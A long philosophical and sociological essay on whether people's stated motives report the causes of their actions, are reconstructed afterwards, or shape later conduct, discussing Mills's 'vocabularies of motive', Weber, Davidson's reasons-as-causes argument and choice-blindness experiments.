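# Do stated motives report why someone acted, or shape what they do?

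## What is at issue when someone says why they acted

A stated motive is the reason a person gives for having done something. Sociologists, philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about what such statements are. Some treat them as reports of what caused the action. Others think people work out a plausible reason afterwards, much as an onlooker would. Still others think the words matter mainly for what they lead the speaker to do next. The disagreement now extends to AI systems, which can produce explanations of their own output on request.

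A woman turns down a promotion, and when a friend asks why, she says "I did it for my family." The sociologist Sarah Damaske interviewed eighty women living in New York City in 2006 and 2007 for her book *For the Family?* (2011), and most of them justified their decisions about work this way, whatever they had decided. Cynthia, whose husband earned six figures, said she had stayed in work to pay for "all the extras" for her children. Virginia said she had left work to be home for hers, but she left only when a new boss reduced her flexibility and belittled her in public. Damaske argues that mothers expect other people to judge them, so they stress the care of their families and play down a disappointment at work or an opportunity they wanted.

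The boss may have influenced Virginia's decision partly through her concern for her children, since a job with less flexibility makes it harder to be home for them. The children were therefore not necessarily a cover story, even if the boss prompted her to leave. His arrival explains why she left when she did, but not why she then stayed at home instead of looking for another job. The belittling has nothing to do with children, so it would be a separate reason for leaving. Interviews cannot show how much each of these counted.

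### Three questions that run together

Arguments about a case like this usually mix up three questions. What do the words "for my family" refer to? What caused the woman to refuse? And what effect does saying the words have?

Sociologists disagree mainly about what a stated motive refers to. Max Weber, according to the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, defined a motive as a complex of meaning that the actor or an observer finds an adequate ground for the conduct. C. Wright Mills, in *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive* (1940), turned from inner sources of action to the words people use to explain themselves, and took motives to be names for the consequences a person expects. On Mills's view, the woman refers to something like the evenings at home that her refusal will secure, whereas on the view he opposed, she refers to a state she was in before she spoke, such as worry or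 love.

Finding out what caused the refusal takes a different kind of evidence. *Evaluating Reasons for Nursing Turnover* compares two ways of explaining resignations among the same hospital's nurses over one year. Exit interviews collected the major reasons given by departing nurses, with no comparison group. A panel study compared the nurses who resigned with those who stayed, and predicted who would leave. Suppose nine in ten leavers complain about the night shifts, and nine in ten of the nurses who stay dislike the shifts just as much. The shifts may still be among the causes of each resignation, but they do not explain why these nurses left and the others stayed.

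The words may lead the friend to stop asking and the woman's colleagues to stop putting her name forward. Mills observed that listeners take what a person says as a sign of what that person will do. They do so whether or not the statement is true.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. If "family" is the excuse her circle accepts, that explains why she might say it even if it were false, but it is not evidence that it is false. Proof that concern for her children caused the refusal would not show that she knows this from the inside, since she could have guessed it correctly.

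### Motives, reasons, intentions and causes

Here, "motive" means whatever someone says moved a person to act. This definition is neutral on the question in dispute, which is whether a motive is an inner state or a form of words. Mills called a speaker's statement of her own motive an avowal, as when the woman says "I did it for my family." He called ascribing a motive to someone else an imputation, as when a colleague says that she was afraid of the extra responsibility.

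Philosophers use "reason" more narrowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations in the light of which someone acted, and both from reasons that merely explain what happened. Its example is Othello, who kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. She is faithful, so her infidelity can't be a normative reason for killing her, and it would hardly favour killing her even if it were real. Her supposed infidelity motivated Othello, and the fact that he believed in it explains the killing.

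Suppose a woman refuses a promotion because she believes it would keep her at the office until eight. She never asks about the hours, and her employer would in fact have let her leave at five. On one common view, her motivating reason is still that the job would keep her until eight, even though this is false. Other philosophers would call a false consideration only an apparent reason. On both views, her belief about the hours helps to explain why she refused.

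Strictly, then, "for my family" names the people who benefit but does not give a motivating reason. The listener has to fill in the consideration, which might be the late hours, a move to another city, or an ailing parent. A phrase that covers so many considerations is hard to prove wrong, which creates a problem discussed below.

Her intention is what she means to do or bring about, here to decline the post and be home for dinner. The encyclopedia's entry distinguishes motivating reasons from goals, intentions, desires, and emotions such as jealousy. A desire or an emotion can move someone to act, but the motivating reason is the consideration that the desire or emotion responds to.

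"Cause" is the widest of these terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys a family of theories on which a cause is something that can be manipulated to change its effect. Roughly, a cause of the refusal is anything that would have changed the refusal if it had been different. The late hours may qualify, and so may a bad night's sleep or a sneer from the manager that she never weighed in deciding.

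A person can also have two reasons and act on only one of them. The woman knows that the hours are long and that she would have to work under a man she dislikes, and she regards each as a reason to refuse. Perhaps only the second moved her, although she could honestly cite both. Donald Davidson's argument that motivating reasons are causes rests on this possibility.

When she speaks also matters. On Sunday she tells her husband, "I'm going to say no, for the family." Her decision may not be final, so the remark is partly a forecast and can still affect the refusal. On Monday she gives her manager the same reason while declining. Stating the reason is now part of the act, since it makes the refusal polite and discourages a second offer. When she repeats the reason to her friend on Friday, it can influence only what she does afterward.

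### Report, reconstruction and shaping

People can give the same reason for a choice but arrive at it in different ways. Lisa Bortolotti, in *Stranger than Fiction* (2017), illustrates this with three imaginary shoppers who each choose a pair of stockings and end up believing, wrongly, that it was the brightest. The case is based on an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which the position of the items influenced people's choices. Sylvia chose her pair because it looked brightest to her, so she is wrong about the stockings but right about her reason. Roberto doesn't know what influenced him and sincerely gives a false explanation, which psychologists call confabulation. Swati, asked why she chose her pair, thinks she is being asked to justify the choice, so she looks for something to say in its favour instead of trying to recall how she made it. A listener who heard only their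 answers could not tell the three cases apart.

Such cases differ in what caused the statement and what the statement then causes. There are three causal arrangements to consider, and each has a test.

| Arrangement | What produces what | Change this | Hold this fixed | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | The process behind the act also produces the statement | The process | The act | The statement changes |
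| Reconstruction | The act, the situation and the audience produce the statement | The act as the speaker understands it, or the audience | The process | The statement changes |
| Shaping | The statement affects what the speaker does next | The statement | Everything else | Later conduct changes |

Each test relies on what philosophers of causation call an intervention (discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). An intervention changes one factor so that any effect on the outcome has to run through that factor. This is hard to achieve with human motives.

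Testing whether the woman's stated motive reports why she refused the promotion would require two versions of her decision, both ending in refusal. In one, she refuses because of the late hours. In the other, the hours are fine, but she refuses because she dislikes the manager. If she says "for my family" both times, her statement does not depend on what moved her. If she names the hours in the first version and the manager in the second, it seems to. But a friend who knew the details of both offers could have guessed the same reasons without any access to her mind. The experimenter therefore needs either to change the decision process in a way outsiders cannot see or to compare her answers with an onlooker's guesses.

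Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, compared people's accounts of their own choices with observers' accounts. Participants made a hundred choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then rated how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights by fitting models to the choices. They also showed each person's choices to an observer, who was paid for accuracy, and asked the observer for the same ratings. The choosers' ratings were closer to the estimated weights. Since both had the same choices to go on, the difference is evidence of privileged access, meaning information about one's own mind that an observer of the same behaviour lacks. Morris and colleagues liken it to hearing a song in one's head rather than inferring the song from one's own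 humming.

This nearly meets the report test, but not quite, because nobody altered the process. A chooser may also draw on long familiarity with her own tastes rather than a memory of how she chose. Still, the comparison with observers guards against the common mistake of assuming that an accurate statement must be a report, since a good reconstruction can also be accurate.

Experiments have come closer to a clean test of reconstruction. In a 2005 study by Petter Johansson and colleagues, participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes presented the other face as the one they had picked. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports that people often failed to notice the swap and readily explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. Because the swap came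 after the choice, it could not have changed the process behind that choice, but it changed which face people believed they had chosen, and their reasons changed too.

If a trick convinced the woman that she had accepted the promotion, she might well still say she did it "for my family." Damaske's interviewees use the phrase to explain both staying in work and leaving it. Only the details would change, from evenings at home to extras like Cynthia's. The test therefore has to examine the specific reason the speaker goes on to give, not just the stock phrase.

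It is unclear how far the swapped-face experiments apply to everyday explanations. They show that people who have been misled about their own choice can reconstruct a reason for it without noticing that they are doing so. Strandberg and colleagues add that earlier analyses found no semantic or emotional differences between explanations of real and swapped choices, which they think makes ordinary confabulation more likely. This is suggestive, but true and invented accounts of why someone liked a face could easily sound alike.

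Changing the audience gives even weaker evidence. The woman might tell her manager that she acted because of the family, and tell her sister that she acted because of the manager. The listener clearly affected what she said. But if she acted for both reasons, she chose a true one to suit each listener, and each statement may be a report.

If stated motives shape action, they should affect what the person does later. A year later the employer offers her another post, and she declines again. This doesn't show that her earlier words had any effect, because a strong concern for her children would produce both the words and the two refusals. A test would have to change the statement and nothing else. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, used a card trick with faces to study whether such reversals carry over into later choices, but swapping a choice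 is not enough alone, because it changes what people believe they chose as well as what they say about it.

Strandberg and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of stating a reason. They secretly moved some of their participants' answers on political questions to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the 140 participants, chosen at random, only had to confirm the answers they saw, while the other half also had to explain them. Attitudes shifted in both groups and were still shifted a week later, and the shift was considerably larger among the people who had given reasons. Giving a reason involves thinking one up as well as saying it aloud, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It also measured attitudes on a rating scale rather than conduct. Voting intentions are a little closer to conduct, but the evidence on them conflicts. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues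 (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found no change in voting intentions in Argentina after altering people's answers, whereas Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, had found that voting intentions shifted in Sweden.

Report and reconstruction are competing accounts of where a statement came from, although a single statement can draw on both. Either kind of statement can also shape what the speaker does later. Suppose the late hours did decide the matter, the woman remembers this, and she would have told her friend something else if something else had decided it. Her statement is then a report. If, having told her friend and heard herself say it, she turns down a week-long conference in the spring that she would otherwise have attended, the statement has also shaped her conduct. In the political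 experiment, by contrast, the reasons people gave were reconstructions, but their attitudes still changed.

A stated motive can also help cause the act it is later used to explain. If telling her husband her motive on Sunday made it harder for her to accept on Monday, then telling him was one of the causes of her refusal, and a complete report on Friday would have to mention it.

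## Mills: motives as names for expected consequences

The woman who tells her husband on Sunday that she will refuse "for the family" has given a motive before acting. C. Wright Mills put cases like this near the centre of his account of motives in *Situated Actions and Vocabularies of Motive*, which the *American Sociological Review* published in 1940. A Brazilian journal published a Portuguese translation, *Ações situadas e vocabulários de motivos*, in 2016. Mills based his boldest claim, "Motives are words," on four premises, which do not all support it equally well.

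### The argument of the 1940 paper

Mills began with language in general. He wanted sociologists to study how talk coordinates what several people do, rather than treat it as expressing something already inside the speaker, an older view he associated with the German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt. If one of two house-painters says "I'll bring the ladder," the other leaves hers at home, and it hardly matters to her plans what feeling or resolve his words express. Stated reasons are also talk, so Mills asked what people use them for.

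He then asked when people bring up motives, since they usually don't. Someone who catches her usual bus is paying attention to the road, and nobody wonders why she boarded it. Mills held that people start talking about motives when something frustrates an act, or when someone does or proposes something unexpected, and another person or the agent herself asks a question. The question goes beyond the facts of the situation, because the people talking are trying to fit their conduct to one another's and to what their circle expects.

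Mills's third premise is that a person chooses between possible acts by the consequences she expects, and that she grasps those consequences by naming them, aloud or silently. The woman considering the promotion might name "home for dinner" as a consequence of declining it and "a better salary" as a consequence of accepting it.

According to Mills, each kind of situation has its own stock of acceptable names for motives, which people learn along with the rules of conduct rather than invent. A mother who tells a child "Don't do that, don't be greedy" teaches him what to avoid and gives him a motive word that he can later apply to himself. Other people therefore impute motives to us before we avow any. Questions about motives often include the possible answers, as in "love or duty?" or "business or pleasure?"

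Mills therefore defined motives as words that stand for the consequences a person expects from conduct that has been questioned. In his usage, the woman's intention is her awareness that refusing will free her evenings, and her motive is the phrase that names this outcome. Mills also interpreted Weber's "adequate ground" socially. For him, a motive is adequate when it satisfies whoever asked and they stop asking.

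The premise about questions does little to support this definition. It is about when people talk about motives, and motives could still be something other than words. Most of the support has to come from the premise about choice. If people can anticipate consequences only by naming them, and choose by what they anticipate, then the names help to produce the act and there is some reason to call them motives. Mills offered little evidence that anticipation works this way, citing only some experiments by C. N. Rexroad on verbalization in multiple-choice tasks.

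### What he took from Mead, Dewey and Burke

Mills took much of this from the American pragmatists George Herbert Mead and John Dewey, who taught together at the University of Michigan in the early 1890s (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *George Herbert Mead*). Mead aimed to study conduct from the outside, starting with what people do to and with one another instead of with private states. Mills also borrowed Mead's phrase "generalized other," meaning the attitude of a whole group, which a person learns to take toward her own conduct. He proposed that it includes a vocabulary of acceptable motives. This explains how a person can face a question about her conduct even when she is alone, since before acting she can ask herself what she could say if she did it and what the group would say.

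Mills took from Dewey the model of a person choosing between acts by their expected consequences. He thought it too baldly utilitarian, so he added that a person usually encounters the alternatives in words, as a question, and that she acts on consequences she has names for. He then applied the amended model to the pragmatists themselves. He observed that words like "useful" and "practical" settle arguments among pragmatists and some other Americans, but that other groups settle theirs with other words.

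Mills also cited Dewey when he refused to explain conduct by "desire" or "wish," arguing that desires themselves need a social explanation. This is a poor argument, because something that needs explaining can still explain something else, as a drought explains a failed harvest.

Mills acknowledged a debt to the literary critic Kenneth Burke, author of *Permanence and Change* (1935). He quoted Burke's remark that our introspective words for motives are rough shorthand for typical patterns of conflicting stimuli. On this view, a man who says he looked over his shoulder "out of suspicion" is summarizing a situation in which some things suggested danger and others safety. A motive word can thus refer to a situation even when it sounds like the name of a feeling. But the quotation supports only part of Mills's definition, which is about the situation a person expects rather than the one she is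 already in.

### Meaning, influence and checking

The paper makes three separate claims. The first is that a statement of motive names a consequence that the speaker expects. Second, Mills suggested that the typical vocabularies of motive for different situations are "significant determinants of conduct," which he called a hypothesis worth testing. Third, he thought that nobody can check a person's words against something of a different kind that would confirm or refute them.

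The claim about meaning fits "for my family" well enough, but it fits some other motives badly. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), called revenge and gratitude backward-looking motives, because the person who acts on them cites something that has already happened. A follower of Mills could answer that the avenger expects to be even with his enemy, but gratitude is harder to explain this way. One woman clears her neighbour's snow because he helped her last winter, and another does it because she wants to borrow his car. Both may expect to please him, but the grateful woman isn't clearing the path to get anything further. Her reason is his help last winter, which is not a consequence of anything she is doing now.

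Mills described several ways words might influence conduct. People often drop an act when they can't find a reason for it that others would accept. An acceptable reason can win allies whose cooperation the act requires and strengthen the agent's own resolve. Someone may begin an act for one motive and adopt a second along the way, and Mills insisted that the second can be effective even if it began as an excuse. He called the stated reason a proximate and controlling condition of the act, and added that "cause" is not an inappropriate word for it. (The Portuguese translation drops a negative and reverses this remark.) He was more careful about large events. He thought that the motives people give in wartime do not cause the war, but that they keep people taking part in it.

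Mills argued that an investigator who suspects someone's stated motive isn't the real one can infer and then verify only another verbalization of the same person, one that was guiding the act when it took place. She can't, in his view, infer physiological processes from speech. He granted that a person may have stomach cramps or adrenalin in the blood, but he thought their relation to social action was very doubtful.

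The claims about meaning and influence don't depend on this conclusion. Even if a scanner could show exactly what moved the woman to refuse, "for my family" could still name the evenings at home she expected, and having said it could still make it harder for her to accept the next offer.

Some of what lies behind the words can probably also be checked. In the study of homes and films, Morris and colleagues checked people's accounts against weights estimated from their choices, and choices aren't verbalizations. Mills anticipated this kind of move in a footnote, where he wrote that an investigator can postulate constructs inside the individual, but that these are hard to verify and explain nothing. But "hard to verify" is a much weaker objection than "impossible to verify," and if a set of estimated weights predicts a person's next choice, it explains something about her.

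All three claims are also difficult to hold together. A test of influence has to separate the effect of the woman's words from that of her concern for her children, which requires some evidence about the concern. Anyone who wants to test Mills's hypothesis therefore has reason to give up his view that only words can be checked.

### The businessman, the monk and the labour leader

Mills tried out the theory on a few short examples. In one, a businessman joins the Rotary Club, a community service association for business and professional people, and starts talking about public spirit. A cynic would say he joined to find customers, and Mills didn't try to settle whether that was true. He argued that if the man can't carry on his business without talking this way, the vocabulary is an important factor in his behaviour. Such a man might turn down a good offer for some land from a company that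 wants to build a tannery beside the school, because he can't think what he would say at the next club lunch. His talk of public spirit would then have affected what he does, even if the cynic is right about why he joined.

It is still unclear whether public spirit or fear of the other members stopped him. If the buyer offered to keep the seller's name secret, a man who only feared the other members would sell, while one who cared about the school would still refuse. Mills added that someone who acts out a role and its motives for long enough often becomes what he at first only wanted to seem. If that happens to the businessman, he will eventually refuse the secret offer too, because the motive he falsely avowed when he joined will have become his real one.

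In another example, a medieval monk writes that he gave food to a poor, pretty woman for the glory of God and the eternal salvation of his soul. Modern readers suspect that he was attracted to her. Mills attributes this suspicion to our own society, where sex is a widespread and influential motive and religious explanations are in decline. But we have no evidence that religious vocabularies were ineffective in medieval monasteries. Mills likewise says that John D. Rockefeller's religious account of his business conduct met with disbelief because religious terms no longer belonged to the conventional vocabulary of business.

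This is a good warning against trusting the suspicion, but it isn't evidence that the monk told the truth. Mills gave no source for the story. Monks also had plenty of words for lust, which they confessed and wrote about at length. They could accuse another monk or themselves of it, but they could hardly use it to justify giving alms. So a group can have words for motives that its members understand but would never use to defend themselves, and the monk's vocabulary doesn't rule out the modern reader's guess. A monastery's records might help if they showed whether he also fed women who weren't pretty.

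In the third example, a labour leader says he acted to raise the workers' standard of living, and a businessman calls this a rationalization or a lie, saying the leader wants more money from the workers for himself. Mills paired this with a dispute between a radical and a college professor. The radical says the professor stays out of radical movements because he fears for his job and is a reactionary anyway. The professor says he just likes to find out how things work. In Mills's view, one man may call a rationalization what another calls a reason, because the vocabulary each accepts varies with the group whose opinion he cares about.

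Mills explained such disputes historically. In small rural societies, he thought, each kind of situation has fixed motives that nobody questions. In cities, several vocabularies compete, and it is no longer clear which one fits which situation. People ask whether a couple married "for love or money" because business terms have spread into a part of life that used to have its own. He thought mixed motives were competing vocabularies within one person.

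This may explain why the businessman thinks first of money, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. If the leader would have dropped the workers' demands as soon as they stopped paying his salary, the businessman has noticed something true about him, whatever group the businessman belongs to.

### Real motives and rationalizations

Mills thought that people who look for the "real" motive behind a "mere rationalization" usually assume that real motives are somehow biological, or at least deeper than speech. His main target was Freud. He used the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry's summary of the Freudian view, which holds that our real motives are the ones we are ashamed to admit. Mills answered that scruples often affect what people do too, since moral words lead them to alter or abandon acts. He also suspected that psychoanalysis produced its own evidence, because Freud's patients used the only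 vocabulary of motives they had, and Freud formed a hunch and guided the talk further.

As support, Mills mentioned that psychoanalysis had never been popular in France, where, he said, the control of sexual behaviour was not puritanical. He admitted in a footnote that some people took this as a point in Freud's favour, but said that his own scheme could explain it just as well. If so, the French case can't help to decide between his scheme and Freud's.

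Mills did offer an alternative to the contrast he rejected. When we ask for someone's real motive, he wrote, we can meaningfully ask only whether the form of words that controlled the act was present, openly or in an incipient form, while the person was acting. Suppose the woman thought "I can't work for that man" as she typed her refusal, and came up with "for my family" on the way to meet her friend. On Mills's view, the first is her real motive and the second is a later one. Both are verbalizations, but they differ in when they occurred and what effect they had.

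This removes the prejudice that a discreditable motive must be the true one. However, the timing of a thought doesn't show that it controlled anything. She might have muttered "for my family" while typing an email she would have sent regardless. Mills's word "controlled" is causal, so his question about real motives becomes a question about what would have happened without them.

Words people say silently to themselves are also as hard to observe as wishes. Mills suggested compiling the vocabularies that people typically use in given situations and checking any imputed motive against them. A researcher could, for instance, list the motives found in religious texts and test how well they explain conduct in different denominations and sects. The researcher could also reject a motive attributed to a monk if nobody in his century could have understood it.

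Mills's account can't distinguish between two people in the same circle. A stated motive that matches the circle's vocabulary may just as easily be a reconstruction as a report.

### Lies, missing words and silent creatures

Mills said in a footnote that stated motives may be lies, since people communicate them, but that this has to be proved, and that a statement isn't a lie just because it is socially effective. He was more interested in the social function of motives than in the sincerity of the people who voice them. His theory can still describe many lies, in which one set of words guides the act and the person later offers another. For example, an embezzler tells himself "this will cover the mortgage" and tells the auditor that it was a clerical error.

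The description fails when the liar never put the truth into words. A man leaves a party, claiming a headache. He hasn't told himself that he can't bear to hear his former wife laughing in the next room, but he knows that he has no headache and roughly what he is getting away from. He is lying about why he left, but the lie doesn't contradict anything he had earlier put into words.

Motives that a person has no word for raise a similar problem. Mills held that an actor's vocabulary limits his motives, and he disliked the phrase "unconscious motive." He said that in such cases we know only that the person didn't voice a motive. He added that not every act has a motive and that not all action depends on language.

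A small boy might always pick a seat where his father can see him, and move when his father moves, even though he has no word for approval and no one has ever asked him about his seat. Mills could define "motive" so that the boy has none, but the boy is plainly after something, and that still needs explaining. The usual explanation is that he wants his father to notice him, but Mills wanted to avoid explanations of that kind.

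Research on animals challenges the premise about choice itself. In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food, then made some of them averse to that food by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea. When these rats got the lever back, now delivering no food, they pressed it less than rats that had learned to dislike a different food. Pressing the lever had never made them sick, so the natural explanation is that they had pressed it for the food they expected, and no longer wanted that food. Infants who can't yet talk will also pull a cloth toward them to reach a toy lying on it, so anticipating a consequence doesn't always require a name for it.

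This does not rule out a weaker version of the premise, which is all the hypothesis about influence requires. Unlike rats, people often act knowing that someone will ask them to justify what they did. In those cases, the available names may well affect which consequences they think about and which acts they are willing to consider.

The hardest case for Mills is two people who give the same reason but later act differently. Suppose two clerks in one office regularly stay late, and each says it is "to help the team." Then the manager who notices when people stay late goes on leave for a month. One clerk starts going home at five, and the other still stays until the work is done. They belong to the same circle, use the same vocabulary and gave the same reason, but something about them already differed before the manager left.

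Mills could say that the first clerk had been telling herself "this will look good" and that these silent words were her real motive. Perhaps she had, but she would have gone home at five even if she hadn't. The clerks differ in how each would act if circumstances changed, and the manager's absence lets us check this without asking either of them anything. That counts against the view that only words can be checked, although "to help the team" can still name an expected consequence and influence anyone who says it. In many offices the manager never goes away, so the clerks behave alike for years and the difference in their motives may make no practical difference to anyone.

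### From motives to motive talk

Sociologists who followed Mills concentrated on what people say after something has gone wrong. Marvin Scott and Stanford Lyman set the pattern in *Accounts* (1968). They defined an account as a statement made to explain unexpected or improper behaviour, and divided accounts into excuses and justifications. A driver who hits a parked car and says the brakes failed is offering an excuse, because she admits the act was bad but denies full responsibility. If she says she swerved to avoid a child, she is offering a justification, because she accepts responsibility but denies that she did wrong. Scott and Lyman also asked what determines whether listeners honour an account.

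Their scheme is clearer than anything in Mills's paper, but narrower. Mills said that people use motives to justify past, present or future acts. Their scheme covers excuses and justifications for misconduct, so it has no obvious place for the woman's remark to her husband on Sunday, before she has refused anything.

Alan Blum and Peter McHugh moved further away from the individual in *The Social Ascription of Motives* (1971). They argued that an observer who ascribes a motive is making behaviour intelligible by treating it as what a certain kind of person would do in a certain kind of situation, not finding a cause inside someone. To call a man jealous, for example, we need to see him as someone with a claim on a person's affection and a rival for it. On their view, the sociologist's task is to describe the rules people rely on when they ascribe motives. This is a sensible account of what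 we need to know to use the word "jealous," but it doesn't establish whether a particular man read his wife's letters because he was jealous.

In *Rescuing Motives* (1983), Steve Bruce and Roy Wallis objected to this whole tendency. They thought that sociologists could not explain people's actions without referring to motives, and that what people say about their own motives is a proper starting point, open to correction by other evidence. People do fit their accounts to an audience, but witnesses also fit their testimony to a court, and we don't dismiss testimony as worthless for that reason.

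Wes Sharrock and Rod Watson replied in 1984 that motives did not need rescuing, because those who study how people ascribe motives had never denied that people have them and were asking a different question. Bruce and Wallis defended their position in a further reply the next year. Sharrock and Watson seem to be right that this research doesn't deny motives, since a study of how juries decide that someone acted from greed doesn't imply that nobody is greedy. But their reply is less reassuring if hardly anyone in the discipline goes on to ask what motives people actually have.

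Colin Campbell made this complaint. In *Reexamining Mills on Motive* (1991), he traced the neglect of motive in sociology to a shift from Weber's interest in subjective meaning to an interest in "motive talk," and identified Mills's work as the link between the two. He objected again in *On the Concept of Motive in Sociology* (1996). He was most blunt in *Motive (Motivation)*, his entry for the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, where he said that the approach effectively treats human conduct "as if it were unmotivated" and concluded that the study of motives in Weber's sense had disappeared from social science.

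The charge fits the successors better than it fits Mills. If Mills had held that conduct is unmotivated, he would have had no reason to propose that vocabularies of motive help determine it. Campbell allowed for this in 1991, when he distinguished Mills's interest in vocabularies from the later interest in talk and observed that nobody had carried out Mills's research programme. But Mills did make the substitution easier, because researchers who believe they can never check anything behind a person's words will naturally end up studying the words.

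*The Continuing Significance of Vocabularies of Motive for Symbolic Interactionist Thought* (2024) reviews recent work and finds it exceptionally productive in documenting how people ward off stigma. It also identifies newer studies of how people account for themselves in times of conflict and when their culture gives no clear guidance. Mills expected vocabularies of motive to compete under those conditions, so some researchers have taken up part of his programme.

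Most studies of how people ward off stigma begin after the act, so they are a poor test of whether vocabularies determine conduct. Suppose a researcher interviews fifty people who falsified their expenses, and each has an excuse that colleagues would accept. The excuses may have made the cheating easier, or people may have thought of them afterwards. The researcher can't tell which, because the sample leaves out anyone who considered cheating, could think of no acceptable excuse, and filed an honest claim.

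## Reasons as causes that a speaker can report

If fifty people who falsified their expenses all have acceptable excuses, we still don't know why any of them did it. Max Weber's definition of a motive in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* includes an "adequate ground for the conduct", which could be just a justification that satisfies everybody but had nothing to do with what happened. But Weber also wanted sociology to explain action causally, so he asked whether a motive makes sense of what someone did and, separately, whether it is likely to have caused the action.

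Weber illustrated the difference with arithmetic. When someone writes down the correct answer to a sum, we can see the sense in it because the answer follows from the rules of arithmetic. But we can learn how often people get the sum right, and which mistakes they usually make, only by observing them. Weber called an account that makes sense of conduct "adequate on the level of meaning," and one that experience shows to be probable "causally adequate." He thought a sociologist needs both, since a statistical pattern that nobody can make sense of doesn't reveal anyone's motive.

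Someone watching a man chop wood can see what he is doing but not why. He may be earning a wage, laying in firewood, enjoying the exercise or working off anger. Any of these would make sense of the chopping, so Weber regarded even the clearest interpretation as only a plausible hypothesis about the cause. He added that a person's conscious motives may hide what is really driving him, even from himself, and that when motives conflict we often can't estimate their strength until we see what he does. To test an interpretation, a sociologist can compare cases that are alike except for the motive. If there are no such cases, she can work out what the person would probably have done without the motive, a procedure Weber called dangerous and uncertain.

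These tests assume that the woodcutter acted on some possible motives and not on others. Weber said little about what that difference is.

### Davidson's argument

According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a history of this debate, many philosophers in the early 1960s were convinced that reasons could not be causes. They would have denied that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" gives a cause of his kneeling. Such a philosopher might say that the decision explains the kneeling by showing that it was a proposal rather than a search for a dropped coin.

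Donald Davidson did most to overturn this consensus, with "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), the first paper in his collection *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). He took a reason to have two parts: an attitude in favour of acts of a certain kind, such as a desire or a sense of duty, and a belief that the act in question is of that kind. The woman who refused the promotion wants to spend her evenings with her children, and she believes that refusing will let her. Davidson agreed that a reason like this shows what the agent saw in the act. In outline, he argued that it must also be a cause:

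1. A person can have a reason for an act, and do the act, without doing it for that reason.
2. So if she acts for one of her reasons and not for another, something must distinguish the reason she acted on.
3. Both reasons may justify the act, and both may fit her situation, so neither justification nor fit can be what distinguishes it.
4. The best available explanation is that the reason she acted on caused the act and the other did not.
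5. Therefore, when we say that she acted because of a reason, we are saying, at least in part, that the reason caused the act.

Suppose the woman is thinking about both the late hours and the manager as she types her refusal, and her friend would accept either as an explanation, but only the manager moved her. On Davidson's view, her dislike of the manager led to the refusal, while her concern about the hours was real but had no effect on it. Her opinion of which reason is better can't explain this difference, since she may think the hours matter more. Davidson later stressed that the reason with the strongest causal influence need not be the one the agent judges best.

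We can usually test whether the manager was why she refused by asking whether she would have taken the job, despite the long hours, under a manager she liked. But this test can fail. Perhaps, with a manager she liked, she would have looked at the school timetable the next morning and refused because of the hours. She would then have refused under either manager, although the manager is still why she refused that evening. So we have to ask how the refusal came about, as well as whether she would have refused anyway. The argument also allows that both reasons may have moved her, with neither strong enough alone.

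The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity and might also benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax is the same whichever reason she acted on, but if she acted to benefit the company, she may well lose interest in the tax once her husband sells his shares.

Most of the dispute is about step 4, which Davidson supported mainly on the grounds that there was no good alternative. A. I. Melden, one of the philosophers he was answering, had proposed that we explain an action by its context. For example, we understand a driver's raised arm as a signal once we know that he is coming to a turn, ought to signal and knows how. Davidson replied that all this could be true and the driver might still have raised his arm for some other reason. He might have been waving to a friend. We can learn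 from the context that he had a reason to signal, but not whether he acted on it.

Philosophers also disagree about what a reason is. For Davidson it is a pair of mental states, but others think it is what someone believes or wants, such as the fact that the job would keep the woman until eight. Hans-Johann Glock thinks this is the real conflict between Davidson and Wittgenstein's followers. But the argument about causes can be made on either view. If the woman's reason was the late hours themselves, we can still ask whether her awareness of the hours or her awareness of the manager caused her to refuse.

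### Are reasons too closely tied to actions to cause them?

Melden also argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect. A spark and a fire are separate things, and we learn from experience that one can produce the other. But we can't say what a desire to refuse a job is without mentioning the refusal. If someone who supposedly wanted to refuse had the chance and no reason not to, but didn't refuse, we might doubt that she wanted to. The desire and the refusal therefore seem to be connected by meaning, and we don't need experience to discover that connection.

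Davidson answered that causal relations hold between events, whereas logical relations depend on how we describe them. Suppose a rock broke the window. If we call the rock's impact "the cause of the breaking", we can say that the cause of the breaking caused the breaking. That sentence is true by meaning alone, but the impact still broke the window. We also often describe an event in terms of its cause. When we call an injury a burn, we indicate what kind of thing caused it, but the heat still caused the injury.

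Davidson also thought that the tie between desires and actions is looser than the objection requires. Something water-soluble dissolves when we put it in water, because that is what "soluble" means. A desire has no single test like this. It can show in feelings, as when the woman is relieved to hear the company has scrapped the post, and in actions that it doesn't justify. I think the objection fails even if we can't describe the desire without mentioning refusals.

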